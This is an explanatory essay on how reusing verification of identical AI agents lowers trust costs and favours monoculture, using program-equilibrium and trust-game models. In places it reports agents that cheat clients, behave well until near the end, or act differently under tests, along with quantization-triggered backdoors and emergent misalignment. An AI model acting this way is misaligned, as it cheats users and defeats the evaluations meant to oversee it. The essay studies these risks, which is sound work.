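# Shared verification costs among identical AI agents and the pressure toward monoculture

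## Agents that read each other's code, and the argument from shared checking costs

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, for instance by negotiating, buying, writing software or directing other programs. Its owner can copy it at almost no cost, so millions of identical agents may be at work at the same time. Anyone who deals with an agent has to decide how far to trust it. One careful analysis of the shared code can inform that decision for every copy, so a widely used agent should take less work to check, per encounter, than a rare one. This saving would give developers and customers a reason to settle on a few designs, but it would also leave them with agents that can all fail in the same way at the same time.

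*Codebase* here means everything that determines how an agent responds to its inputs: the weights of its model (the numbers learned in training), the software around the model, the agent's standing instructions and its tools. A *copy* is one running instance of a codebase. A *monoculture* is a population in which most agents run one codebase or a few very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a field planted with a single variety.

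The argument that easy checking leads to monoculture has more than one source. The oldest is a branch of game theory about programs that can read each other's code.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Defecting against a cooperator pays best, mutual cooperation comes next, then mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector pays worst. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

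| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gains a point by defecting whatever Column does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing alone.

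In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. In the paper's example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some disk space to public use, and each would prefer to use the other's space while keeping their own closed. Each submits a program, and a computer runs both. Tennenholtz uses John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore make its action depend on the text of its opponent. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, from which neither player gains by switching to a different program.

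Suppose both programmers submit the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the game is played only once, with no chance to retaliate later. Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. Every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure against hostile opponents is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

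That range includes bad outcomes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Readable code makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma but does not guarantee it.

### CliqueBot and DupocBot

In 1984, R. Preston McAfee described a version of the program that cooperates only with an exact textual copy of itself, and J. V. Howard described another in 1988, both well before Tennenholtz. The program's usual name, CliqueBot, comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, and it decides by comparing two files, without needing to understand its opponent.

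The drawback is that even a trivial difference in code can stop these agents from cooperating. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to one of two identical programs. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the two programs now defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues expected a population of such agents to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

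DupocBot bases its choice on what the opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses it, along with several other programs, under the name DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". The program checks every text up to a maximum length for a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot, like CliqueBot, never cooperates with a defector. Both are *conditional cooperators*, meaning that they cooperate only if they find that the other side will cooperate.

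When DupocBot meets its own copy, both programs cooperate if the limit on proof length is generous enough. This case is much less obvious, because each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on for ever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which states that whenever a formal system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the sentence itself. (Critch and colleagues rely on a version that keeps track of proof lengths.) Here the sentence is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can see that if this sentence has a short enough proof, the search will find it, DupocBot will cooperate,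 and the sentence will be true. By the theorem, the proof therefore exists, so both searches find it, and each program cooperates because it has proved that the other will.

The two programs don't need to have the same text for this to work. Barasz and colleagues showed that FairBot, an idealised predecessor of DupocBot with no limit on proof length, cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Oesterheld showed that, with suitable settings, every pairing of four conditional cooperators cooperates, even though some of them search for proofs and another runs its opponent. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. If all agents could reason as DupocBot does without using any time or compute, they would have little need for a common codebase, only for code whose cooperation others can verify within the length limit. Critch and colleagues note that an agent made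 of "spaghetti code" gets no reward from DupocBot, however cooperative it is.

### What checking costs

Reading a program doesn't reduce the payoff of Tennenholtz's players, and searching for a proof doesn't reduce DupocBot's. Real checks, however, use resources. Critch and colleagues concede that a blind search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, since each extra character multiplies the number of candidate texts by the size of the alphabet.

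Agents can also simulate each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that choose their actions by running their opponents, and so treat any two opponents that behave alike in the same way. Two programs that simply simulate each other never stop. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates without simulating with some small probability, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each nested run has that small chance of ending the chain. If the chance is 5%, the chain averages 20 runs (a simple calculation that isn't in Oesterheld's paper), which is a substantial burden when a single run already takes a lot of compute.

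Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, did put a price on computing. In Fortnow's model a player whose program takes *t* steps receives the payoff multiplied by δ^*t*, where δ is slightly below 1; Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹². The payoffs in the table above then give a rough limit on how much checking is worthwhile. A player who reaches mutual cooperation after *t* steps keeps 3δ^*t*, while one who defects at once, and meets defection, keeps about 1. Checking pays only while 3δ^*t* exceeds 1, which means up to about 1.1 trillion steps. (This threshold is an illustration worked out from Fortnow's formula and does not appear in the paper.)

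Agents will check each other's code only where they gain from it, even if checking takes very little time. Fortnow constructs a game in which the first player can secure a payoff of 1 with a fixed move, and the intended outcome also gives that player 1. Running the more elaborate program that the intended outcome requires takes a little time and earns the first player nothing extra, so the first player skips it. The second player then takes advantage, and the intended outcome does not occur.

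Fortnow's model covers a single game and counts each player's computation against that player, so nobody can save computation by reusing an earlier result. Critch and colleagues come close to the idea of reuse when they remark that if the search routine first tries the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate, both programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Finding the proof takes a lot of computation, but checking it takes little, and once somebody has found it, every later pair of DupocBots can use it. But a ready-made proof applies to particular programs, and Critch and colleagues mention a trade-off between flexible implementation standards and fast verification. They leave as an open problem how far two implementations can differ before the shortcut stops working.

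"Checking" here covers two activities. A *full check* analyses how a codebase will behave, by reading, proof, simulation or testing, at a cost *C*. An *identity check* confirms that a given agent runs a codebase that someone has already analysed, at a lower cost *h* per encounter. CliqueBot performs only an identity check, while DupocBot, in its basic form, performs a full check at every meeting.

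Barasz and colleagues briefly consider giving CliqueBot a list of approved source codes and letting it cooperate with any program on the list that would cooperate back. They dislike this approach because the list is brittle and all the relevant reasoning has to happen outside the program, before the game. But reasoning in advance is attractive on cost, because the full check, at cost *C*, is done only once for each entry, and each later meeting costs only *h*. This could also create pressure toward uniformity, since a list of ten codebases needs ten full checks and a list of one needs only one.

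### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the argument from shared checking costs runs as follows.

1. A full check of a codebase has a high fixed cost, which does not depend on how many copies are running.
2. The result holds for other copies, so anyone who can confirm that an agent is a copy can reuse it.
3. The more encounters share one full check, the less each of them pays, so common codebases are cheaper to trust than rare ones.
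4. Agents, customers and developers therefore drift toward the common codebases, and a flaw in one of these hits all of its copies together.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. The claim that a full check takes a lot of work has good theoretical support, though exponential search times are a poor guide to how much work it takes to test an actual AI agent. For many parties, limited access is as much of a problem as the work involved. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because an outsider can often only send queries to a deployed model, or may know only which company it comes from. Such an outsider has to rely on a check already done by someone with better access.

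In Tennenholtz's setting, a check of one program also holds for its identical copies, because identical programs that receive identical inputs choose the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. It is an open question how much of this result holds for deployed agents, which accumulate memory and meet inputs that the checker never tried.

If the results of checking one agent carry over to identical copies, it follows almost by arithmetic that agents with common codebases take less work to check per encounter. This holds only if confirming that two agents are identical takes little work and the parties share what they find. A customer who insists on doing the full check alone saves work only on their own repeat encounters. Shared checking also makes it easier to learn how a common agent behaves, which may be unwelcome, since a thorough check of the most popular agent might reveal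 that it cheats.

The claim that agents will drift toward common codebases is the least established. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every agent rewards cooperation that is easy to verify. Even if such conditions exist, they would favour legible agents, which could still have many different designs. A monoculture would emerge only if the saving from reuse outweighed what users gain from variety.

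Copies of one codebase share its flaws, but they fail together only if the same trigger reaches them at about the same time. A popular codebase may also attract more scrutiny and so contain fewer flaws. Whether the extra scrutiny makes up for the wider damage depends on numbers that are not part of the argument.

### Where the parts came from

The nearest precedent for the argument is a passage about brain emulations, which are software models that mimic a human brain closely enough to do its work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) observed that every copy of a saved emulation begins with the same motives and loyalties. Testers could put copies through "exhaustive psychological testing" and staged situations, and inspect the software directly, until they had a clear picture of those loyalties. They could then make any number of copies from the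 same saved state. Shulman also noted that the result might not last, because copies have different experiences and their values may change. The paper proposed that copies consent in advance to being deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh ones.

The passage contains the expensive check, its reuse, and a rule for keeping the result valid. It also gives a different account of how such copies would spread. Shulman expected competition to push emulations' wages down to the cost of running them. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one lineage outbid the rest for computing power. Easily established trust between strangers comes up mainly in a discussion of treaties, where two countries that distrust each other rely on joint inspection teams of copies and regularly reset them to their saved states. Shulman meant the idea to apply beyond emulations. A talk from January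 of the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), was about intelligent software in general.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that relying on a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, and the emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson did expect the workers within one range of tasks to be copies of a single, intensely trained emulation, and thought they would find it a bit easier to coordinate. This would produce many local monocultures, one per trade. It also suggests a limit to the savings from shared checks, because at some point the benefit of using a better-suited specialist outweighs the effort of another full check.

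The warning about shared flaws comes from an earlier debate over software monoculture. In 2003, Dan Geer and other security researchers argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, extended the worry to AI agents. Only well-resourced organisations can afford to train a leading model, and they can spread the cost over millions of instances, so many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar models. Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents will share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases, and that overlapping training data may make even separately built models alike. They recommend diversifying both the agents and their underlying models.

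Hammond and colleagues attribute uniformity to the cost of training, while the argument from shared checks attributes it to the effort needed to establish trust. Both involve a large fixed investment shared by many copies, and both favor uniformity, but one pressure could weaken without the other. Hammond and colleagues note that new developers had recently built state-of-the-art models more cheaply. Cheaper training makes it easier to bring out a new codebase, but it does not by itself make it easier for a stranger to find out whether that codebase is safe to deal with.

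## How reuse lowers the price of checking an agent

Sharing a check saves clients money. It may also change how agents behave, because a developer who expects clients to check has less to gain from an agent that cheats. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this reaction with a game in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn in advance what the other will do. The game covers a single encounter but is simple enough to extend to many copies of an agent.

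### The trust game

In the paper's main example, a client has $100,000 in savings and is considering hiring an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which the client and the developer split equally. But the developer may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The client can walk away, in which case neither side gains or loses. The client can also pay *c* to simulate the assistant, which means running its code in an isolated environment to see whether it will cooperate. The paper sets *c* at $7,000, the price of hiring a programmer. A client who simulates then trusts an assistant that cooperates and walks away from one that defects.

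The payoffs, in thousands of dollars and with the client's first, are:

| | Developer cooperates | Developer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Client trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Client walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Client simulates** | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

Without the bottom row, the client never does business with the developer, because it expects the developer to defect. A developer that is trusted earns 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating.

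Adding the bottom row doesn't lead to reliable cooperation either. If the developer always cooperated, the client would save *c* by trusting blindly, and the developer would then do better by defecting. In the equilibrium with trust, both sides therefore randomise, and each must be indifferent between its options. Suppose the developer defects with probability *d*. The client's expected payoffs are:

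- 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* from blind trust
- 25(1 − *d*) − *c* from simulating

These are equal when 100*d* = *c*, so the developer defects with probability *c*/100, or 7% in the example. If the client simulates with probability *s* and otherwise trusts blindly, cooperating earns the developer 25 either way. Defecting earns 150 if the client trusts blindly and nothing if the client simulates, or 150(1 − *s*) on average. The two payoffs are equal when 1 − *s* = 25/150 = 1/6, so the client simulates with probability 5/6.

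Substituting *d* = *c*/100 into the first expression gives the client an expected payoff of 25 − 1.25*c*, which is 16.25 when *c* is 7. The developer gets 25. The client falls 8.75 short of the full 25 because, on average, it loses 5.83 to simulations, 1.17 to betrayals, and 1.75 because there is no profit to share when the developer means to defect.

Since walking away guarantees the client 0, trust requires 25 − 1.25*c* to be at least 0, and *c* can be at most 20. The same reasoning works for other stakes. If cooperation earns the client *g* and betrayal costs *L*, a check is worth buying only up to a price of *gL*/(*g* + *L*). (This general formula follows from the same algebra but isn't in the paper.)

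Kovařík and colleagues prove that this result holds in a broad class of games where a lack of trust in one player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In these games, if simulation takes few enough resources, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it.

The equilibrium without trust remains, however. If the developer is almost certain to defect, the client walks away without simulating, and the developer has no reason to change. This outcome is stable when the developer would defect at least 72% of the time with *c* at 7, or at least 97.2% of the time with *c* at 0.7. Cheaper checks narrow the range, but simulating an agent that is certain to defect is never worth the cost. The outcome disappears only if somebody pays clients to check, which makes simulating profitable in itself. Even that might not work in practice, since a paid client would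 be tempted to check sloppily and keep some of the money, as Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*.

### Why cheaper checks change the developer's behaviour

In the equilibrium with trust, the client simulates 5/6 of the time at every price below 20, because the client's rate of checking has to keep the developer indifferent and the developer's payoffs don't depend on the price of simulation, *c*. The developer's rate of defection has to keep the client indifferent, so it is proportional to *c*. If the price halves and the developer keeps defecting as often as before, simulating becomes clearly better than blind trust. The client then always simulates, and the developer can no longer profit from defecting. Equilibrium returns only when the developer defects half as often.

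Simulating saves the client 100 whenever the developer would have defected, so what the client learns is worth 100*d* on average. In equilibrium, this equals *c*, the cost of simulating.

The same pattern appears in the older inspection game, which Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) re-examine in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. Citizens decide whether to commit a crime that earns them *g*, with a punishment *p* if an inspector catches them. Inspectors decide whether to pay *k* for an inspection, which earns them a reward *r* if it uncovers a crime. In equilibrium the crime rate is *k*/*r* and the inspection rate is *g*/*p*, so heavier punishment leads to fewer inspections and leaves crime unchanged. The choice between blind trust and simulation is an inspection game with *k* = *c*, *r* = 100, *g* = 125 and *p* = 150, which gives the same rates of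 *c*/100 and 5/6. (The gain of 125 is the difference between 150 and the 25 that the developer would have earned honestly.)

People follow this logic only in part. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009), 196 people played a version of the game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Raising the punishment from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) reports a later experiment that is closer to the case of cheaper checks. When inspectors had stronger incentives, there was less crime, as the theory predicts, but there were also more inspections, which it does not predict.

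Experiments therefore give some support to the most important prediction here, that cheating falls when checking pays better. Human clients would probably also check more often as checks got cheaper, which would give developers even less reason to cheat.

The exact rates are less reliable. When Ishikawa and Fontanari modelled large populations that learn by imitating whoever is doing better, crime and inspection rates circled the equilibrium without settling there. In small populations, chance eventually eliminated one of the behaviours. A defection rate of 7% is better read as the centre of these swings than as a forecast.

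### Spreading one full check over many encounters

Suppose now that one full check costs *C* and serves *n* encounters with copies of the same codebase. Each encounter also needs an identity check at cost *h*, because a developer could supply fake code or change the code after sharing it, a problem that Kovařík and colleagues raise even for a single encounter. The cost of checking per encounter, or *amortized cost*, is then

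*c* = *C*/*n* + *h*.

This formula can replace the simulation cost in the trust game. That step and all the figures that follow from it extend the 2023 paper and do not appear in it. The table assumes a full check costs $700,000, so *C* is 700, and compares free identity checks with ones that cost $2,000 each.

| Encounters sharing the check | *c* if *h* = 0 | Client's payoff per encounter if *h* = 0 | Client's payoff per encounter if *h* = 2 |
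|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0 (no trust) | 0 (no trust) |
| 35 | 20 | 0 (break-even) | 0 (no trust) |
| 50 | 14 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 7 | 16.25 | 13.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 24.1 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 24.9 | 22.4 |

If identity checks are free, trust requires at least 35 encounters, because 700/35 is 20. Most of the saving comes early. Going from 35 encounters to 100 adds 16.25 to the client's payoff per encounter, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds less than 1. After that, the identity check is almost the whole cost. A $2,000 check keeps the client's payoff below 22.5 however common the codebase becomes, and a check of $20,000 or more rules out trust altogether.

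The developer's payoff, by contrast, jumps from 0 to 25 per encounter once trust becomes possible and stays there however far the cost of checking falls. A developer therefore has a strong reason to get a codebase past the threshold, but gains nothing per encounter from lowering that cost further. The game leaves out prices, and a developer who could raise them could capture part of the client's saving.

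Dividing *C* by *n* also assumes that every client contributes, but in equilibrium one in six trusts blindly and might refuse to pay. If only the clients who use the check pay for it, each share is a fifth larger, and the threshold rises from 35 encounters to 42.

Evaluation costs from 2026 give some idea of how large *C* might be. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one evaluation on PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Running it eight times to measure the agent's consistency brings the cost to more than $75,000. Repetition matters because agents can be erratic. On one customer-service test, performance dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a lower figure, a median of roughly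 $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks.

A client with $25,000 to gain could pay for any of the single evaluations without sharing the cost. Reuse matters much more when the stakes are small. Suppose an agent handles purchases, and each deal earns the client $25 while a betrayal costs $100. A check is then worth at most $20 per deal, so an $800 evaluation needs 40 deals to pay for itself, a $9,500 evaluation needs 475, and eight repetitions of the $9,500 evaluation need 3,800. These figures are probably too low, because the benchmarks mostly measure how well an agent does its work, and investigating whether it would cheat could cost far more.

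An alternative to sharing an evaluation is to make it smaller, but this works less well for agents than for simpler systems. Hugging Face reports that researchers can cut the computation for older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best factor is between 2 and 3.5. Reuse can reduce the cost much further, since a check that serves 1,000 encounters costs a thousandth as much per encounter.

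But the savings arise only if others reuse the check. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests on the same models, because most evaluators publish only a final score, not the detailed records others could reuse. In the formula, *n* counts only the encounters that rely on the same check.

### One decision for every copy

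Putting *C*/*n* into the trust game has an awkward consequence. The game treats each encounter as a separate choice by the developer, but if the developer could choose separately for each copy, a check of one copy would say nothing about the others. Sharing a check makes sense only if the developer chooses once, when writing the codebase. (The model in this part is again an extension, not a result from the paper.)

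Suppose the developer decides once whether all *n* copies will cooperate or defect, and a client who will deal with all of them, or a group acting together as one client, decides once whether to pay for a full check. For simplicity, identity checks are free. Every payoff in the original table is now *n* times as large, while the full check still costs *C*. Blind trust earns the client 25*n*(1 − *d*) − 100*nd*, and checking earns 25*n*(1 − *d*) − *C*. These are equal when *d* = *C*/(100*n*). The developer's payoffs have all grown by the same factor, so the client still checks with probability 5/6.

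The client is betrayed only if the developer defects and the client hasn't checked. The probability of this is *C*/(100*n*) × 1/6, or *C*/(600*n*), and the loss is 100*n*. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of *C*/6, which doesn't depend on the number of copies.

| Copies | Chance of an undetected betrayal | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 in 30 | $3.5 million | $117,000 |
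| 100 | 1 in 86 | $10 million | $117,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 857 | $100 million | $117,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 8,571 | $1 billion | $117,000 |

Betrayal becomes rarer as the codebase spreads, because the client has more at stake and would always check if the developer defected as often as before. Each betrayal is larger in the same proportion, so the average loss from betrayal stays at *C*/6. The client's other costs don't grow with *n* either. Spending on checks averages 5*C*/6, and profit lost when the developer means to defect averages *C*/4. The total cost of distrust is therefore always 1.25*C*, or $875,000 here. An identity check that costs money would add to this total with every encounter.

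A risk-neutral client, who cares only about the average outcome, should welcome this. The gains from cooperation grow with every copy while the cost of distrust stays fixed, so more copies are always better for this client. A risk-averse client would accept a lower average outcome to avoid very bad ones, and may seriously object to a small chance of losing $100 million even though the expected loss is only $117,000.

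Strategic behaviour gives the risk-averse client some protection. Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, studied how a player's attitude to risk affects an opponent who has to keep that player indifferent. Blind trust is the riskier option because it ends in a large gain or a very large loss, while checking limits the loss to *C*. At the old rate of defection, a risk-averse client would strictly prefer to check, so the developer has to defect less to make the client indifferent again. This choice meets the conditions of one of their theorems, which implies that the client's average earnings rise with the client's risk aversion.

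For example, suppose the client counts every dollar lost as two. With 1,000 copies, the developer's rate of defection falls from 0.7% to about 0.35%, and the expected loss falls from $117,000 to about $59,000. (These figures are illustrative and not from Engelmann and Steiner.) But the loss in a bad case is still $100 million. Engelmann and Steiner's result concerns average earnings in money, not whether the client feels better off.

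For the expected loss to stay at *C*/6, whoever decides whether to check must also bear the full damage. Suppose the client goes bankrupt after losing $10 million, and creditors or customers bear the rest. Beyond 100 copies, extra losses give the client no further reason to check, so the rate of defection stays at 7%. With 10,000 copies, the chance of an undetected betrayal is 1 in 86 instead of 1 in 8,571, and the expected loss across everyone affected is about $11.7 million.

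It also holds only for deliberate betrayal. A developer who weighs the chance of detection will defect less often as the stakes rise, but accidental bugs don't become rarer because more money depends on the code. If every codebase had the same fixed chance of a serious undetected bug, the expected loss would grow in proportion to the number of copies.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because its figures apply only if every encounter goes wrong before the client can react. If the client notices the betrayal after *m* encounters and stops, a developer who defects from the start earns at most 150*m*, compared with 25*n* for cooperating throughout. Defecting from the start therefore earns less than cooperating if *m* is less than a sixth of *n*, even against a client who never checks. The developer could get around this with an agent that behaves well for most of its encounters and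 cheats near the end.

Clients who meet the same partner many times can also check less by stopping once the partner has proved reliable. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) uses *trust* in this sense. In the paper's models of repeated encounters, strategies that no longer monitor every round spread in a wide range of games, and they promoted cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large. Clients can reduce checking this way even with an agent that nobody else uses, because it depends on their own history with that agent.

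### When the agent randomises

All of these results assume that a simulation correctly predicts the real encounter, so the agent must be unable to tell the two apart. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of advanced AI may stop meeting this condition.

The 2023 game also assumes that the client learns exactly what the agent will do, including the outcome of any random choice. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues drops this assumption, so a simulation reveals only the probability of each action the agent might take. That seems closer to what a shared check can achieve, because an analysis done once, in advance, can establish how often agents running the same code will cheat, but it cannot predict their random choices in thousands of later encounters.

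The change removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game. In the 2024 version, cooperation earns each side 20, a betrayal costs the client 100 and earns the developer 100, and simulation costs the client 2. Suppose the developer plans to submit an agent that always cooperates. An agent that cooperates 99% of the time would earn the developer slightly more, and a client who had simulated it would still trust it because the expected return is positive. The same reasoning applies at 98% and at lower rates. At 85%, the client's expected return from trusting only just covers the cost of the simulation. But a client who has already simulated can't recover that cost and will trust any agent with a positive expected return, so the developer can lower the rate to just above 83.3%, the point at which trusting breaks even.

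At that point a client who simulates pays 2 and gains almost nothing from the deal, so simulating isn't worthwhile. Without simulation, the developer has no reason to cooperate, and the client walks away. Reuse doesn't solve this problem, because if trusting after a check earns the client nothing, even a tiny share of the check's cost is too much to pay.

Both papers assume that a client who has simulated an agent will then do whatever pays best. A client who could commit in advance to rejecting every agent that cooperates less than 99% of the time would stop the slide. A shared checker might provide such a commitment by fixing a pass mark and publishing only whether a codebase meets it. (Neither paper analyses this arrangement.)

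The 2024 paper finds another solution, which is to let the client also trust the agent partially, for instance by keeping the money where it is harder to steal but earns less. Under partial trust, each side earns 10 if the agent cooperates, while the client loses 25 and the developer gains 25 if the agent defects. The developer now has a reason not to lower the agent's chance of cooperating below about 88%, because a client who simulated the agent would then switch from full to partial trust, and the developer would earn less. At 88% the client expects to earn about 5.9 before the cost of the check, so checking can be worth its cost.

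In this equilibrium the developer mostly submits the 88% agent and occasionally one that always defects. The client sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially without checking. Kovařík and colleagues show that the always-defecting agent appears with a frequency proportional to the cost of simulation, so amortization matters again. With these payoffs the frequency works out at *c*/25, and the equilibrium needs *c* to be at most about 4.76. A full check that costs 700 would have to serve at least 147 encounters. (The last three figures are calculated here from the paper's payoffs.)

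Kovařík and colleagues also prove that simulation can help when the two sides need to coordinate as well as trust each other. But they show that deciding whether simulation makes both players better off is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Games that cheaper checking makes worse

Outside trust games, the ability to simulate can harm either player. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only benefit the player who simulates. For example, if two players bet on whether one can guess the number the other picks, the picker wants simulation to be as expensive as possible.

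Simulation can also hurt the player who is able to use it. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues gives this example, with the payoff of the row player, who can simulate, listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player responds with Down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player can simulate, the column player can choose Right, expecting the row player to see this and respond with Up. That gives the row player 1 instead of 2. Simulation therefore creates a second equilibrium that is worse for the row player, even when simulating is free and voluntary.

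In another example, one player invites a partner to join a startup that will earn each of them 100. If the partner joins, they protect their share with a four-letter password. The first player could try to guess it and end up with 200, but a wrong guess leads to prison. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk, so the partner can safely join. But if the first player can easily simulate how the partner will choose the password, theft becomes profitable. The partner foresees this and refuses to join, and both lose the 100 they would have earned.

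Reuse can make a safe situation of this kind dangerous. A successful theft adds 100 to the first player's payoff, so a simulation that costs 700 is not worth running for one theft. If eight partners let copies of the same codebase choose their passwords, and one simulation reveals all eight, the cost per theft drops to 87.5 and stealing becomes profitable. (This calculation again extends the paper's example.) Randomness protects cooperation here instead of undermining it. As the 2024 paper points out, a simulation that reveals only probabilities does not help a thief find a randomly generated password, so the partner can safely join.

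## When a result for one copy holds for another

Dividing the cost of a full check by the number of encounters assumes that the result applies to every copy the clients meet. This assumption holds for Tennenholtz's short programs, but a deployed agent has many more parts, and its developer, owner or users can change several of them without changing its name.

### What has to match

| Part | How two agents with the same name can differ |
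|---|---|
| Weights | The provider sends some requests to a cheaper or newer model |
| Numerical precision | One server keeps the weights as 16-bit numbers, while another rounds them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory |
| Surrounding software | Servers run different versions of the program that feeds the model its inputs and filters its outputs |
| Standing instructions | Each customer writes its own |
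| Tools | One copy can only search the web, while another can also make payments |
| Memory | Each copy keeps notes from its own earlier work |
| Later fine-tuning | A customer trains the model further on its own data |

Two copies of a model that differ only in numerical precision can behave differently, even though rounding the weights usually has little effect on test scores. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built models that behaved normally at full precision but became malicious once a user rounded the weights, for instance writing code with security holes. An evaluator who examined only the full-precision file would have cleared them.

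Fine-tuning can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code.

An agent's memory changes without anyone deciding to change it. Shulman's remedy for emulations, regularly replacing them with fresh copies of a tested state, would also work for agents. An agent that restarts from its tested state before every job can't drift, but it also can't learn a customer's habits.

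Even perfectly matched copies may not give identical replies. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which a chip adds up numbers. This changes the rounding errors, which occasionally lead the model to pick a different word, and the rest of the answer then changes too. The company removed the variation by rewriting the routines that do the arithmetic, which made the model somewhat slower. Without such a fix, checking one copy can establish only how often copies tend to do something. In that case, Kovařík and colleagues found, simulation stops helping in the basic trust game.

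How much has to match between two copies depends on what the evaluator found. If the surrounding software blocks every payment above $100, that limit still holds when the model's weights change. A finding that the model lacks the knowledge to do something dangerous still holds under new instructions, but may not hold after fine-tuning or with a new search tool. A finding about honesty in negotiations could depend on every row of the table.

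### What the check has to establish

Identical copies act differently in different situations, and usually they should. DupocBot, for instance, cooperates with its copy but defects against a defector. So watching one copy cooperate once reveals little about the next encounter. A result carries over to other copies only if it covers a range of inputs. An example is that the agent never moves a client's money to an account the client hasn't approved, whatever messages it receives.

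DupocBot's proofs are about a single opponent, but a proof can also cover infinitely many inputs. Nobody can yet prove much of interest about the behaviour of a large language model, so evaluators test a sample of situations instead. If they try *N* randomly chosen situations and see no betrayal, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of betrayal is below about 3/*N*. For 3,000 tests, that limit is about 1 in 1,000.

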